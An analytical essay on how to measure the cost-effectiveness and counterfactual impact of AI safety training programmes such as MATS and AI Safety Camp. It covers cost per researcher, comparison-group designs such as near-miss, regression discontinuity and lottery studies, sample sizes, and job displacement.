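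The highest cost estimate is 65 times the lowest, with a factor of 5 coming from the budget and a factor of 13 from the conversion rate. Neither extreme is a good estimate. The 20.8% includes people with prior AI research experience who would probably have published anyway. The 1.6% is hard to reconcile with the tracking study. If the camp converted 8 people in three editions, it converted at least 8 of the 249 overall, or 3.2%, which gives a cost of about $94,000 on the larger budget. The cost could still be higher than $187,500. If most of the eight would have entered the field without the camp, the true rate is close to zero and the cost per new researcher has no upper limit.

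The conversion rate and the budget also come from different versions of the camp. The 101 people attended three editions averaging about 34 participants, while the budget is for about 100 a year. If the camp grew by accepting less committed people, the rate will have fallen. A commenter on the assessment objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to treat as one programme. Holton agreed that this was a problem for the earliest camps, which met in person, and said it was why he trusted the figures from the fourth to sixth more.

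### Comparing the camp with research grants

Donors need a point of comparison to judge a cost per researcher. Holton and Yagudin used the grants database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many independent AI safety researchers. Grants that involved "upskilling", meaning time to study before doing research, averaged $53,000 a year. They argued that even if every such grant produced a new researcher, the camp's cost per researcher was similar or lower.

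The assumption that every grant succeeds is generous. If only half do, each new researcher costs $106,000. But the $53,000 is an annual rate, and four months of study at that rate costs about $17,700, which is within the camp's range of $12,000 to $30,000. The grant also covers living costs, while the camp relies on 150 unpaid hours. Kidd points out that many grant recipients have also enrolled in MATS, so the same researcher may have needed both.

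The comparison also depends on the camp's budget. With $300,000 for 100 people, the camp costs less than $53,000 per new researcher only if it converts more than 5.7% of them, which is within Holton's range. With $60,000 it needs to convert only 1.1%, which it does even on the pessimistic survey figure. The camp is now asking for $126,000, and if 159 people take part, it needs to convert about 1.5%. On these numbers the camp looks like good value, as long as its larger editions convert people at even roughly the same rate as the smaller ones.

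Using the same database, Holton and Yagudin estimated that an established AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year to fund. They compared this with about $40,000 to create a new one, which is close to what a 7.9% conversion rate gives on the larger budget. But the $80,000 pays for a year of research, whereas the $40,000 does not include the new researcher's salary.

If an AI company or a government pays that salary, the donor gets all the newcomer's later research for $40,000. If the donor has to pay it, five years of the newcomer's work costs $440,000, which would fund an existing researcher for five and a half years. The initial $40,000 is then a small part of the total, and the donor has to ask whether the newcomer's project is better than the one the money would otherwise have funded. A commenter added, and Holton agreed, that the relevant alternative is the weakest project that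 would still have received funding, because that is the one a new proposal displaces.

Figures from MATS suggest that donors often pay again after a programme ends. According to Kidd, 63% of its past fellows had applied for funding to continue as independent researchers straight after the programme, and 85% of those had received it, so donors funded the next stage for about 54% of fellows. Follow-on projects from AI Safety Camp had raised roughly $600,000 in outside grants. Holton and Yagudin list this money among the camp's achievements, but it is also a cost to funders.

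A programme's budget can leave out much of what it costs to bring someone into the field. In a comment on the assessment, a former participant wrote that he had left his job and spent four months on his camp project and on learning the subject, while taking BlueDot's introductory course. He then attended two stages of MATS. By the time he wrote, he had spent about a year on independent research and had funding for another eight and a half months. At $80,000 a year, the post-MATS funding alone would come to about $137,000. The camp's share of the total was probably around 1%, though he says he got his start there.

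Holton guessed that producing new researchers did more for the field than giving established ones more money, partly because newcomers can attract funding from companies and governments. He thought the answer would change if the field lacked money rather than people. Kidd called the comparison a false equivalence, because a donor can't fund good independent researchers unless somebody has trained them.

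### ML4Good's assessment

ML4Good published its impact assessment in 2026, after the audit of 17 programmes had criticised the standard of evidence in the field. It had already used the assessment in a funding application. The assessment gives a fully loaded cost per outcome, the response rate to the alumni survey, an estimate for alumni who didn't reply, and the limits of its method.

A modeller's assumption about people who don't reply to a survey changes the cost per outcome as well as the placement rate. Suppose ten bootcamps cost €300,000 and train 200 people, of whom 100 answer a survey and 30 report a career change. Each change cost €5,000 if the other 100 changed careers at the same rate, €10,000 if none of them did, and about €6,700 if they did so at half the rate. Only about a tenth of participants answered AI Safety Camp's survey, so the first two assumptions give costs that differ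 by a factor of about ten.

ML4Good set its outcome measures before it sent out the survey, so it could not pick the most flattering ones after seeing the answers, but it had not set them before the bootcamps ran. It has also not compared its participants with rejected applicants, but says it aims to do so for its next cohort.

The cost of an average career change may matter less to ML4Good than these calculations imply. A member of its team who has rated hundreds of applicants says the organisation runs each bootcamp mostly for its three best participants, who often have more impact than all the others combined. A €30,000 budget works out to about €10,000 for each of the three. ML4Good still admits more people, partly because it can't be sure in advance who the best three will be and partly because a larger group costs less per person.

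## What participants would have done without the programme

Any estimate of the cost per new researcher depends on p₀, the share of participants who would have entered AI safety anyway. Most programmes estimate p₀ by asking participants to guess. A better method is to follow similar people who didn't take part, but none of the 17 programmes in this year's audit has published results from this method.

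### How selection inflates placement rates

Programmes try to admit people who will do well, and some of those people would have done well anyway. Suppose 500 people apply for 50 places on a fellowship. Fifty of the applicants are able and determined, and 80% of them will be working in AI safety in 18 months whether or not they get a place, compared with 10% of the other 450. If the organisers admit those 50, they can report an 80% placement rate even if the fellowship changes nothing, because of selection bias.

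Comparing the fellows with everyone the organisers turned away does not remove it. The gap between 80% and 10% looks like an effect of 70 percentage points, when the true effect is zero. If r is the share of rejected applicants who enter the field, the gap has two parts:

p₁ − r = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₀ − r)

The first bracket is the conversion rate the modeller wants to know. The second is selection bias, which accounts for the whole gap in this example. Selection bias shrinks as the comparison group becomes more like the people who got in.

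MATS selects partly on traits that would probably take people into the field anyway. It required applicants to its summer 2026 cohort to rank the risks from AI, and scored how closely their rankings matched a reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors listed 15.1% of the applicants with the closest matches as preferred candidates, and 3.8% of those with the loosest. MATS (2026) also found that the references that best predicted selection came from people at AI safety organisations, but that the number of kinds of AI safety activity on an application hardly predicted selection. MATS's fellows therefore probably have a higher p₀ than its applicants as a whole, but these figures don't show how much higher.

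Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot Impact's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because its subject already interests them, so organisers will never know which of participants' later steps the course caused. That is too pessimistic for programmes that turn people away, because they can compare participants with rejected applicants, who were also interested enough to apply.

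### The audit of 17 programmes

The audit covered most of the best-known programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship. The evaluation specialist who wrote it was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI tools to find the published figures, then checked each one against the live page.

| What a programme could publish | Programmes that had published it (of 17) |
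|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A fully loaded cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that claimed a counterfactual effect relied on participants' own reports. Yet according to the audit, all 17 programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they could use rejected applicants as a comparison group.

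The audit covers only what programmes publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never released them. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these investigations used a comparison group, so the findings may justify Coefficient Giving's own grants, but other donors can't use them.

The richest organisations tended to disclose the least. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kairos raised its $50 million after a retrospective that covered around 80 people and that it called shallow. Kidd thinks the camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded organisations had little reason to commission one. If so, programmes have produced little of this kind of evidence because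 major funders have not made it a condition of their grants.

### What participants' own guesses can show

MATS has asked its alumni more than most programmes have about what they would have done without it. Its survey of the 2021 to 2023 cohorts had a 46% response rate, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. When asked about speed, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

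The 78% combines people who answered "possibly" with people who answered "probably". With "possibly" taken as a 25% chance and "probably" as 75%, MATS would deserve credit for about 20% of these publications if everyone in that group had answered "possibly", and about 59% if everyone had answered "probably". A modeller needs separate figures for the two answers or, ideally, a numerical probability from each person.

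The audit's most striking finding, in its own view, is that 30% of alumni would have attended for no stipend. It takes this as a sign that MATS may be choosing people who would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but someone might also work unpaid because MATS offers a mentor they couldn't get anywhere else, in which case its effect on them could be large. Alumni's willingness to attend unpaid shows how much they wanted a place, but not what they would have done without one.

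Participants may also overstate a programme's effect on them because they are grateful or believe that programmes like it do good. Closer questioning can reduce such claims, as it did for 80,000 Hours. They can also understate the effect if they are now settled in a career and have forgotten how unsure they once were.

Questions about facts are more reliable than questions about what alumni would have done. Alumni know whether they already had a job offer when the programme began, which other programmes had accepted them, and when they first applied for work in the field. These answers can show that a programme doesn't deserve credit for a placement, as with the six ARENA participants who already had jobs, but they can rarely prove that it does.

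Programmes could also test how accurate the guesses are by asking all applicants, before announcing decisions, what they would do without a place. Suppose 70% of the people they then reject had expected to go into AI safety anyway, but only 45% do so. The organisers would know that applicants overestimate how likely they are to persist, and could adjust the answers of the people they admitted.

### Following near-miss applicants

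The simplest comparison is with near-miss applicants, the people a programme rejected just below its threshold. The audit's author and several commenters set out how to do it, and the work involves no new survey:

1. Choose the outcome. The audit suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Write down the definitions and the planned analysis, and post them publicly with a date before anyone looks at the results.
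3. Take the application scores and list the lowest-scoring people the programme admitted and the highest-scoring people it rejected.
4. Look up both groups in the same way, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings. The person who decides which jobs count should not know who got in.
5. Compare the share of each group that reached the outcome.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Programmes keep in touch with their alumni and lose track of rejected applicants, so they will find more of the alumni's jobs even if the two groups have done equally well. Many alumni also list the fellowship on LinkedIn, so someone would have to remove it from each profile before another person could judge the career without knowing who took part.

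Without the second step, a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering.

#### Are near-misses really similar?

The comparison works only if people just above and just below the threshold would have had similar careers without the programme. Some evidence suggests that programmes can't rank close candidates well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. It describes fine distinctions within the top fifth as largely guesswork. Over three cohorts, an online coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards.

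One senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers also show this difficulty. The average rating changed by only 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. One of the two strongest performers had started below average. A gap of a few tenths of a point between the last person admitted and the first person rejected is therefore weak evidence of which one will do better.

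This evidence has two weaknesses. MATS could compare ratings only among the people it admitted, who were all fairly strong, and a test predicts less well within a narrow group than across all applicants. The ratings also measure how well people did research, not how determined they were to work on AI safety. Of two equally able applicants, the one who scores higher for motivation may be more likely to enter the field without help, so near-miss comparisons will tend to overstate a programme's effect slightly.

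#### Rejected applicants who get in later

Applicants who narrowly miss a place often apply again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Some will get in on a later attempt, and the programme will then have affected both the participants and the rejected applicants they are compared with.

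Suppose MATS raises a person's chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points, and a quarter of narrowly rejected applicants attend a later cohort and benefit equally. Comparing accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones will then give a gap of only about 11 points. Excluding those who attended later would overstate the effect, because it would remove some of the most able and persistent people from the comparison group. A better correction is to keep everyone in the group set by their first admission decision and divide the gap by the difference in attendance, here 100% minus 25%, which gives 11.25 ÷ 0.75 = 15 points.

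Some applicants who narrowly miss a place will join a different fellowship. A donor deciding whether to fund one programme should keep them in the comparison group, because the other fellowships would exist without that programme. The same comparison would understate the value of fellowships as a whole.

### Regression discontinuity

A regression discontinuity design uses the scores of many applicants, not only those nearest the cutoff. The evaluator plots the outcome against the application score, fits one line to rejected applicants and another to admitted applicants, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

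Suppose a programme admits applicants who score 70 or more. Among rejected applicants, the share who enter AI safety rises steadily from 20% at a score of 50 to 45% just below 70. Among admitted applicants, it rises steadily from 60% at 70 to 80% at 90. If the scores are evenly spread, 32.5% of the rejected group and 70% of the admitted group enter the field, a difference of 37.5 points. But the gap at the cutoff is 15 points. If the programme has the same effect on everyone, the other 22.5 points are selection bias.

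Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff works only if nothing else changes abruptly there. It fails if reviewers raise the scores of applicants they like so that they pass. The cutoff must also affect who gets a fellowship. For its empirical research track, MATS used AI models to score applications and sent about the top 600 people on to the final stage. The people ranked 590th and 610th are probably very similar, but mentors almost never choose anyone near the bottom of the final stage. Neither is likely to get a fellowship, so comparing them reveals little about what a fellowship does. The cutoffs that decide who gets a fellowship come later, when each mentor's team ranks its own applicants.

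#### Results from grants and start-ups

Researchers have used this design to study programmes much like AI safety fellowships. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a large academic funding programme to test whether early success itself makes later success more likely. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, applicants just above the funding threshold later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it. Winning gave people more resources to apply for other grants, and unsuccessful applicants stopped competing.

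This result suggests that a place on a selective programme can change a career a great deal even if the selectors can't distinguish between applicants just above and just below the cutoff. It also exposes a weakness in using near-misses as a counterfactual, because rejection may discourage them, and nobody would have been rejected if the programme hadn't existed. Suppose 60% of fellows and 45% of near-misses enter AI safety, but 50% of the near-misses would have done so had a rejection not discouraged them. The fellowship then adds only 10 of the 15 points between the groups, and the other five are harm it did to people it turned away. One remedy is to contact near-misses, and the University of Amsterdam's *Inequality in science funding* (2018) suggests that funders encourage them to apply for a follow-up grant.

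The same method can help separate the effects of a programme's parts. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018), in *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance*, examined Start-Up Chile, which gave new companies money and shared office space, and gave some of them schooling in entrepreneurship as well. They found that schooling combined with money and office space significantly improved the companies' performance, but found no evidence that money and office space alone did. AI safety fellowships also combine money, an office, teaching and a mentor. A similar evaluation could show donors whether a cheaper version would work as well, though researchers may not respond to the same things as founders.

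### A lottery among close candidates

A lottery removes systematic differences between participants and the people they are compared with. Suppose a fellowship has 120 places. It could admit the 60 strongest applicants outright, then draw the other 60 at random from the next 120. The 60 drawn and the 60 not drawn would differ only by chance at the start, so any large difference between their later careers would probably be due to the programme.

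If selectors can tell which candidates are better, a lottery will turn some of those candidates away. Kidd objects to lotteries because he expects very advanced AI within a few years, so every cohort matters, and because he thinks weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. These are reasons to limit the lottery to candidates the selectors can't confidently tell apart. His objections are weaker for that group, because MATS's own analysis suggests that selectors are mostly guessing there.

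Some people would also find it unfair to lose a place by chance. One commenter on the audit suggests telling applicants about the draw before they apply, and giving the losers a certificate saying they reached the final group. The certificate would be kind, but it would weaken the experiment, because a stronger CV is one of the main benefits MATS alumni report and the losers would get some of that benefit too.

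### Matched controls

Programmes without usable scores can look for people who resemble their participants in other ways. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) did this in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* for people who applied to Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. They kept the 859 applicants who reached the last stage, then dropped 45 unsuccessful ones who had won a similar award elsewhere. That left 814 applicants, 408 of whom had won the council's award.

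The winners were younger on average than the losers, and more likely to have held funding and to have applied before. To correct for this, Stavropoulou and Viney used each person's record to estimate their chance of winning. They then gave more weight to people whose records resembled those of the other group, until the two groups matched on every recorded trait.

After weighting, winners raised 0.6 standard deviations more research money a year than losers, but overall they published no more papers and received no more citations. Women who won received more citations than comparable women who lost, while there was no such difference among men, so an average effect of about zero can hide a benefit to some participants. Stavropoulou and Viney also cite Jacob and Lefgren, who found that a grant of about $1.7 million from the US National Institutes of Health led to only one extra publication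 over five years.

An AI safety programme might help people win jobs and grants without making their research more productive. An evaluator who counted only placements would miss this.

Matching can balance only recorded characteristics. If the committee favoured one applicant over another with the same record because of better ideas, the weighting will not correct for it, and the estimated effect of the award will include the effect of those ideas. Dropping the 45 people who won awards elsewhere probably inflated the estimate too, because it removed some of the strongest unsuccessful applicants.

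#### The EAGx conference study

A closer example comes from effective altruism. James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024), members of the committee that organised a 2023 EAGx conference in Australia, surveyed attendees before the event and again six months later. They asked the same questions of people on the movement's Australian mailing list and in its Facebook groups who had not attended. They then compared how much each group had changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

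Attendees and non-attendees already differed before the conference. Attendees had been to 5.7 effective altruism events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for non-attendees, and had 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9. They had also donated less (A$839 compared with A$2,430). Anyone relying on a single survey after the conference would have counted many existing friendships as effects of the conference.

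Of 20 numerical measures, only donations changed by significantly different amounts among attendees and non-attendees, falling by $1,263 among non-attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this difference is spurious because the first survey followed the end of Australia's tax year, when some people make their only donation of the year, and the second did not. Nothing else changed significantly, and they could rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures.

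The result is weaker evidence against the conferences than it seems. Only 78 people took part, including about 15% of attendees. If a conference changes the lives of one attendee in ten, the survey would have reached only a handful of them. A member of the team that supports the conferences replied that the study was probably too small, and that its questions were mostly about habits, whereas the events aim to create new jobs and collaborations. Both points are fair, but supporters then need other evidence that the conferences lead to those jobs.

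The study took about A$4,000 and 100 hours of work, and 42% of each group dropped out between the two surveys. It did not use the conference's admissions process to choose a comparison group, though it could have.

*Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes how Leaf, which runs fellowships for young people choosing degrees and careers, gave residential programmes a lower priority after a rigorous follow-up of its 2023 residential fellowship had disappointing results. Leaf turned to online fellowships, which looked promising on application numbers, engagement and participants' own reports. The residential fellowship had therefore been tested more strictly than the online ones.

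### How many people a comparison needs

Small cohorts are the main practical obstacle to all these designs. Suppose 60% of admitted applicants and 45% of a comparison group go on to work in AI safety. Evaluators usually want 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five, and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when none exists. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

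n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + r(1 − r)] ÷ (p₁ − r)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates, n is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 people in each group. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Admitted against comparison group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
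| 60% against 30% | About 40 |
| 60% against 45% | About 170 |
| 60% against 50% | About 380 |
| 60% against 55% | About 1,530 |

LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so it would need 11 to 15 cohorts to reach 170 participants. ARENA would need seven rounds the size of its last one. MATS's summer 2026 round had about 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list. Comparing those two groups would detect a 15-point difference only about half the time, even if nobody on the waiting list got in later. If a quarter of near-misses did attend later, the measured gap would shrink to about 11 points and the evaluator would need about 300 people in each group.

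Regression discontinuity needs even more people because it estimates outcomes at the cutoff, where each fitted line ends and is least precise. If scores are evenly spread on each side of the cutoff and the lines are straight, the design needs four times as many people as a lottery, or about 680 on each side. That is roughly 30% of all the graduates that research fellowships were on track to produce in 2026. A lottery needs about 170 people in each group, which it would reach in three cohorts if it drew 60 winners and 60 losers from each.

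Programmes will therefore have to pool their data, which requires them to agree on which jobs count and when to check participants' employment. *Improving Impact Infrastructure in the Talent Space* recommends standard indicators for organisations that help people with their careers, and raises the possibility of an independent evaluation agency. It also cites a 2024 finding that Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) and EA Funds supplied 80% of the money in this wider field, so these two funders could do a lot to set common standards.

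The evaluator should calculate the gap between participants and rejected applicants within each programme, then average the gaps. Pooling all the applicants would compare MATS fellows with people a less selective bootcamp turned away. Even the average of the gaps may not describe any single programme well. If MATS added 25 points and a bootcamp added five, a donor who assumed 15 for each would underestimate MATS and overestimate the bootcamp.

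A small study still has some value if readers treat its result as a range. Suppose 16 of 27 ARENA participants and 12 of 27 near-misses end up in AI safety. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to 41. The interval includes zero, but that doesn't show that the bootcamp doesn't work. A donor who had believed that the bootcamp caused nearly all the placements would still have good reason to lower their estimate of its effect.

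### Objections to these comparisons

#### The best participants are far from the threshold

A member of ML4Good's team objects that a near-miss study would compare the 15th candidate with the 16th but find no match for the top three, who matter most to the organisation. The audit's author replies that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without a programme, so its effect may be largest for applicants near the cutoff.

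A programme may have the least effect on whether its strongest participants enter the field and still get most of its benefit from them, if their careers are worth much more than the others'. Suppose a bootcamp raises the chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points for each of 12 ordinary participants, but by only 5 for each of the top three. If a top participant's career is worth more than 12 ordinary ones, most of the bootcamp's benefit comes from the top three. A threshold study can't measure that benefit. It can show whether a donor should pay for ten more places, but not whether the programme should exist.

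A programme could learn a little about what its best candidates would have done without it by looking at people who turned down a place. But these people may have declined because they had a better offer, in which case comparing participants with them would make the programme look less useful than it was.

#### Some programmes admit everyone above a fixed standard

The audit describes admission cutoffs as fairly arbitrary because many programmes have far more applicants than places. The ML4Good team member replies that a bootcamp may admit everyone who meets a fixed standard. For example, it might take 15 of 100 applicants, but would have taken 25 if 25 had been good enough.

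A fixed standard suits a regression discontinuity design just as well, provided the organisers set it before they see who falls on each side. Inconsistent scoring may be a bigger problem. One commenter, who has managed technical hiring in industry, found after a failed round that interviewers had been using the same label for different qualities. If the meaning of a 7 changes from one cohort to the next, pooling the scores will group dissimilar applicants together. Programmes can easily check for inconsistency wherever two reviewers have scored the same application.

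#### Mentors choose their own fellows

Kidd describes mentors as MATS's main client. They are volunteers and pick whom they work with, so MATS can't impose a lottery on them. But as the audit's author replies, MATS can still look back at past decisions.

An evaluator could compare the lowest-ranked person each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked person that mentor did not accept, which would also keep the two people's research interests similar. With about 100 mentors, this would give about 100 pairs per cohort, so two cohorts could be enough to detect a 15-point difference. In practice there would be fewer pairs, because some runners-up receive an offer from another mentor, and the waiting list for summer 2026 had only 63 people.

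A comparison can also measure the time MATS saves its fellows, which Kidd considers the programme's main benefit, if the evaluator records when each person starts work in AI safety. Suppose 60% of fellows and 45% of near-misses work in AI safety after 18 months, but both groups reach 60% after three years. An evaluator who checked only at three years would find no effect. If the gap between the groups averaged 15 points for 18 months, the programme would have added about 0.22 years of work per fellow.

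#### Applicants did not agree to be studied

People apply to a fellowship to get a place, not to take part in research on their careers. According to the audit, a programme should therefore get fresh consent from past applicants before reusing their scores, or write a formal assessment of why its interest in the research justifies using them. Either way, it should replace names with codes and report no individual results.

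If programmes ask past applicants for consent, rejected applicants who have left the field may be the least likely to reply, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. This is easier to avoid with future cohorts, because programmes can include a consent tick-box on the application form, before anyone knows the result. Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons for sharing information about participants and job applicants with their consent, which could make it easier to follow people from one programme to the next.

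## Whether a filled job adds to the field

Comparing participants with rejected applicants can show whether a fellowship brought someone into AI safety, but not whether that person's employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. If it would have, the newcomer has displaced another candidate, and the employer gets the same work done as it would have anyway. A placement adds a worker to the field only if the person would not have entered otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job.

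### From placements to additional workers

Suppose a fellowship spends $5 million on 100 fellows. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Group | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 100 | $50,000 |
| Fellows who get a job in AI safety (80%) | 80 | $62,500 |
| Those who would not otherwise have entered the field (30% of the 80) | 24 | About $208,000 |
| Those whose employer would not have found anyone as good (40% of the 24) | 9.6 | About $521,000 |

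The fellowship could truthfully advertise an 80% placement rate, although it spends more than eight times as much per worker added to the field as it does per placement.

The 40% is the hardest of these numbers to find out, and none of the 17 programmes in this year's audit has published anything on it. 80,000 Hours has come closest, by reporting 15 hires of people the employer had not otherwise been considering. Even then, the employer might have found someone just as good. The audit suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Managers may overrate the person they have just chosen, but they know far more than that person about the alternatives.

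The $521,000 also depends on what happens to the 14 or so runners-up who lost a job to one of the other new entrants. The field doesn't grow if a runner-up returns to a job outside it, but it does if she takes another AI safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty. If a quarter of the runners-up filled such jobs, the fellowship would have added about 13 workers, at roughly $379,000 each.

One candidate may be only slightly better than another. If a fellow does 10% more useful work than the runner-up would have done, and stays for five years, the field gains half a year of work. A modeller who only asks whether the runner-up was equally good will count the gain as either zero or a whole new worker.

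### What the field is short of

Displacement is most likely where good candidates outnumber jobs. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of published evidence on hiring and finds that shortages differ greatly between kinds of work. She estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows will graduate in 2026, and concludes that the field has a strong supply of junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them.

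John Teichman reached a similar conclusion for MATS Research, which runs MATS, after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. Żurek draws on Teichman's work, so her review does not independently confirm it. But MATS trains mostly junior researchers and has no obvious reason to understate the demand for them.

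Job adverts support the same conclusion. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), an unsigned web page, covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Organisations fill many jobs without advertising them, and fellows also go to AI companies, universities and governments, so the true number of junior openings is much higher than four. Still, a junior job will often have several good candidates.

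In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS reports that fellowship applications are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would grow nearly sixfold in three years and the number of researchers would only about double. Kidd takes this as evidence that the field needs more founders and training programmes. But a shortage of jobs would produce the same figures, and in that case more training would mainly increase competition for those jobs.

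Displacement is probably less common outside junior research. Kairos says that adverts for research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for other jobs, such as running programmes, often attract five or fewer qualified applicants, even when hundreds of people apply. Kairos had an interest in describing a shortage, because it was launching a programme to train people for such jobs when it published this. Żurek also finds that senior operations staff are scarce, and that few programmes train people in information security, although nearly half the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours's board required it.

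Grantmakers may be even scarcer, with an estimated 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander recalls asking Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, why charities couldn't just hire bright young people. Hazell replied that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of experience. Yet Hazell's own job at Coefficient Giving was his first full-time one in AI safety after graduate school, so part of the shortage may come from employers asking for too much experience. Żurek found no solid evidence for or against a shortage of founders.

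A programme that trains research managers could add more workers than it places. Suppose an organisation has money for five junior researchers but nobody to supervise them. If a programme supplies a manager and the organisation then hires five good candidates who would otherwise have left the field, the field gains six people. Even at $600,000 per manager, each additional worker would cost $100,000, about a fifth of the figure for the invented fellowship. Żurek notes that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so such a programme could recruit people research fellowships reject.

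#### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job, yet jobs in the field often stay open for months. Some of the professionals said that employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

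The interviews support two explanations with different implications for a programme. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. If none of the 670 applicants could do the job, a programme that trains someone to do it adds a worker. But another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. If 20 people could do the job, training one more adds very little, and a programme would help more by showing the employer which of the 20 to trust.

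### Paying for training or paying for jobs

Donors can add researchers by paying for their training or their jobs. Holton and Yagudin call these push and pull in their assessment of AI Safety Camp. A push helps someone complete a stage of their career, through a course, a fellowship or a grant to study. A pull offers money, usually a salary, to people who have completed the stage, which gives others a reason to complete it too.

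In early 2024 Holton and Yagudin estimated that a junior independent researcher earned about $60,000 a year. Technical staff at private organisations earned $200,000 to $300,000 before bonuses and shares, and some at OpenAI or Anthropic received around $1 million including shares. Holton and Yagudin concluded that attracting a researcher with a salary costs far more than bringing one in through the camp, although only the salary pays for research.

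The hypothetical fellowship spends $521,000 for each worker it adds to the field, not counting the worker's salary. Holton and Yagudin estimate that funding a researcher costs $80,000 a year, so the same money would employ one of the displaced runners-up for six and a half years. If good candidates are leaving the field because they can't find jobs, a donor should therefore fund salaries before more training. This no longer applies once there are no more good candidates to hire, or nobody is free to supervise them.

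Training looks most cost-effective when somebody else pays the later salary, but the employers with the most money also tend to attract the most applicants. An AI company that can offer $300,000 would probably have found someone nearly as good without the programme, so the donor may have paid to change who got the job. Researchers who live on grants don't take anyone's job, but their grants might have gone to somebody else. In MATS's survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently, so for some programmes displacement through grants matters as much as displacement through jobs.

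Holton and Yagudin noticed that many open questions in AI safety had nobody working on them, but couldn't tell whether the field lacked researchers or money. A general lack of money is a less plausible explanation now that Coefficient Giving is committing much more, but some good projects may still go unfunded because too few people are available to assess them.

### Benefits that remain when someone else would have taken the job

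Even if somebody equally good would eventually have taken every job that a programme's participants got, the programme could still have helped employers and researchers.

#### Earlier entry

One professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. If a fellow can start after two months, the employer gains six months of work, even if it would eventually have found someone equally good.

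In the invented fellowship, about 70 of the 80 placements added no one to the field. If each of those placements filled a job three months sooner than otherwise, they would add about 17.5 years of work in total. The 9.6 additional workers would provide 48 years of work if each stayed for five years, so faster hiring would raise the total by more than a third.

Kidd says that MATS emphasises speed because researchers take a long time to train, often drop out, and often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. He also says that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers. That is a reason to offer more places, but it also suggests that fellows compete for jobs with people who are nearly as good. Training a fellow faster adds work sooner only if a job or grant is available when they finish.

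#### Screening

Reading 670 applications takes about 56 hours at five minutes each, and employers don't learn much from it. Teichman's interviewees said that direct experience of working with someone, or a strong reference from a colleague they trust, was better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. A mentor who has worked with a fellow for ten weeks can provide such a reference. The reference saves employers time even if they would have hired someone equally good without it. To measure the saving, the audit suggests asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

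If screening is the main benefit, a full research fellowship may be an expensive way to provide it. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Others wanted longer assessments, because three-month projects often failed to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

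#### Better matching

A programme can also help people find work that suits them. If two researchers each have the job that the other would do better, swapping them adds nobody to the field but makes both more productive. In MATS's survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme, and some of those partnerships may have improved the respondents' work without changing who had a job.

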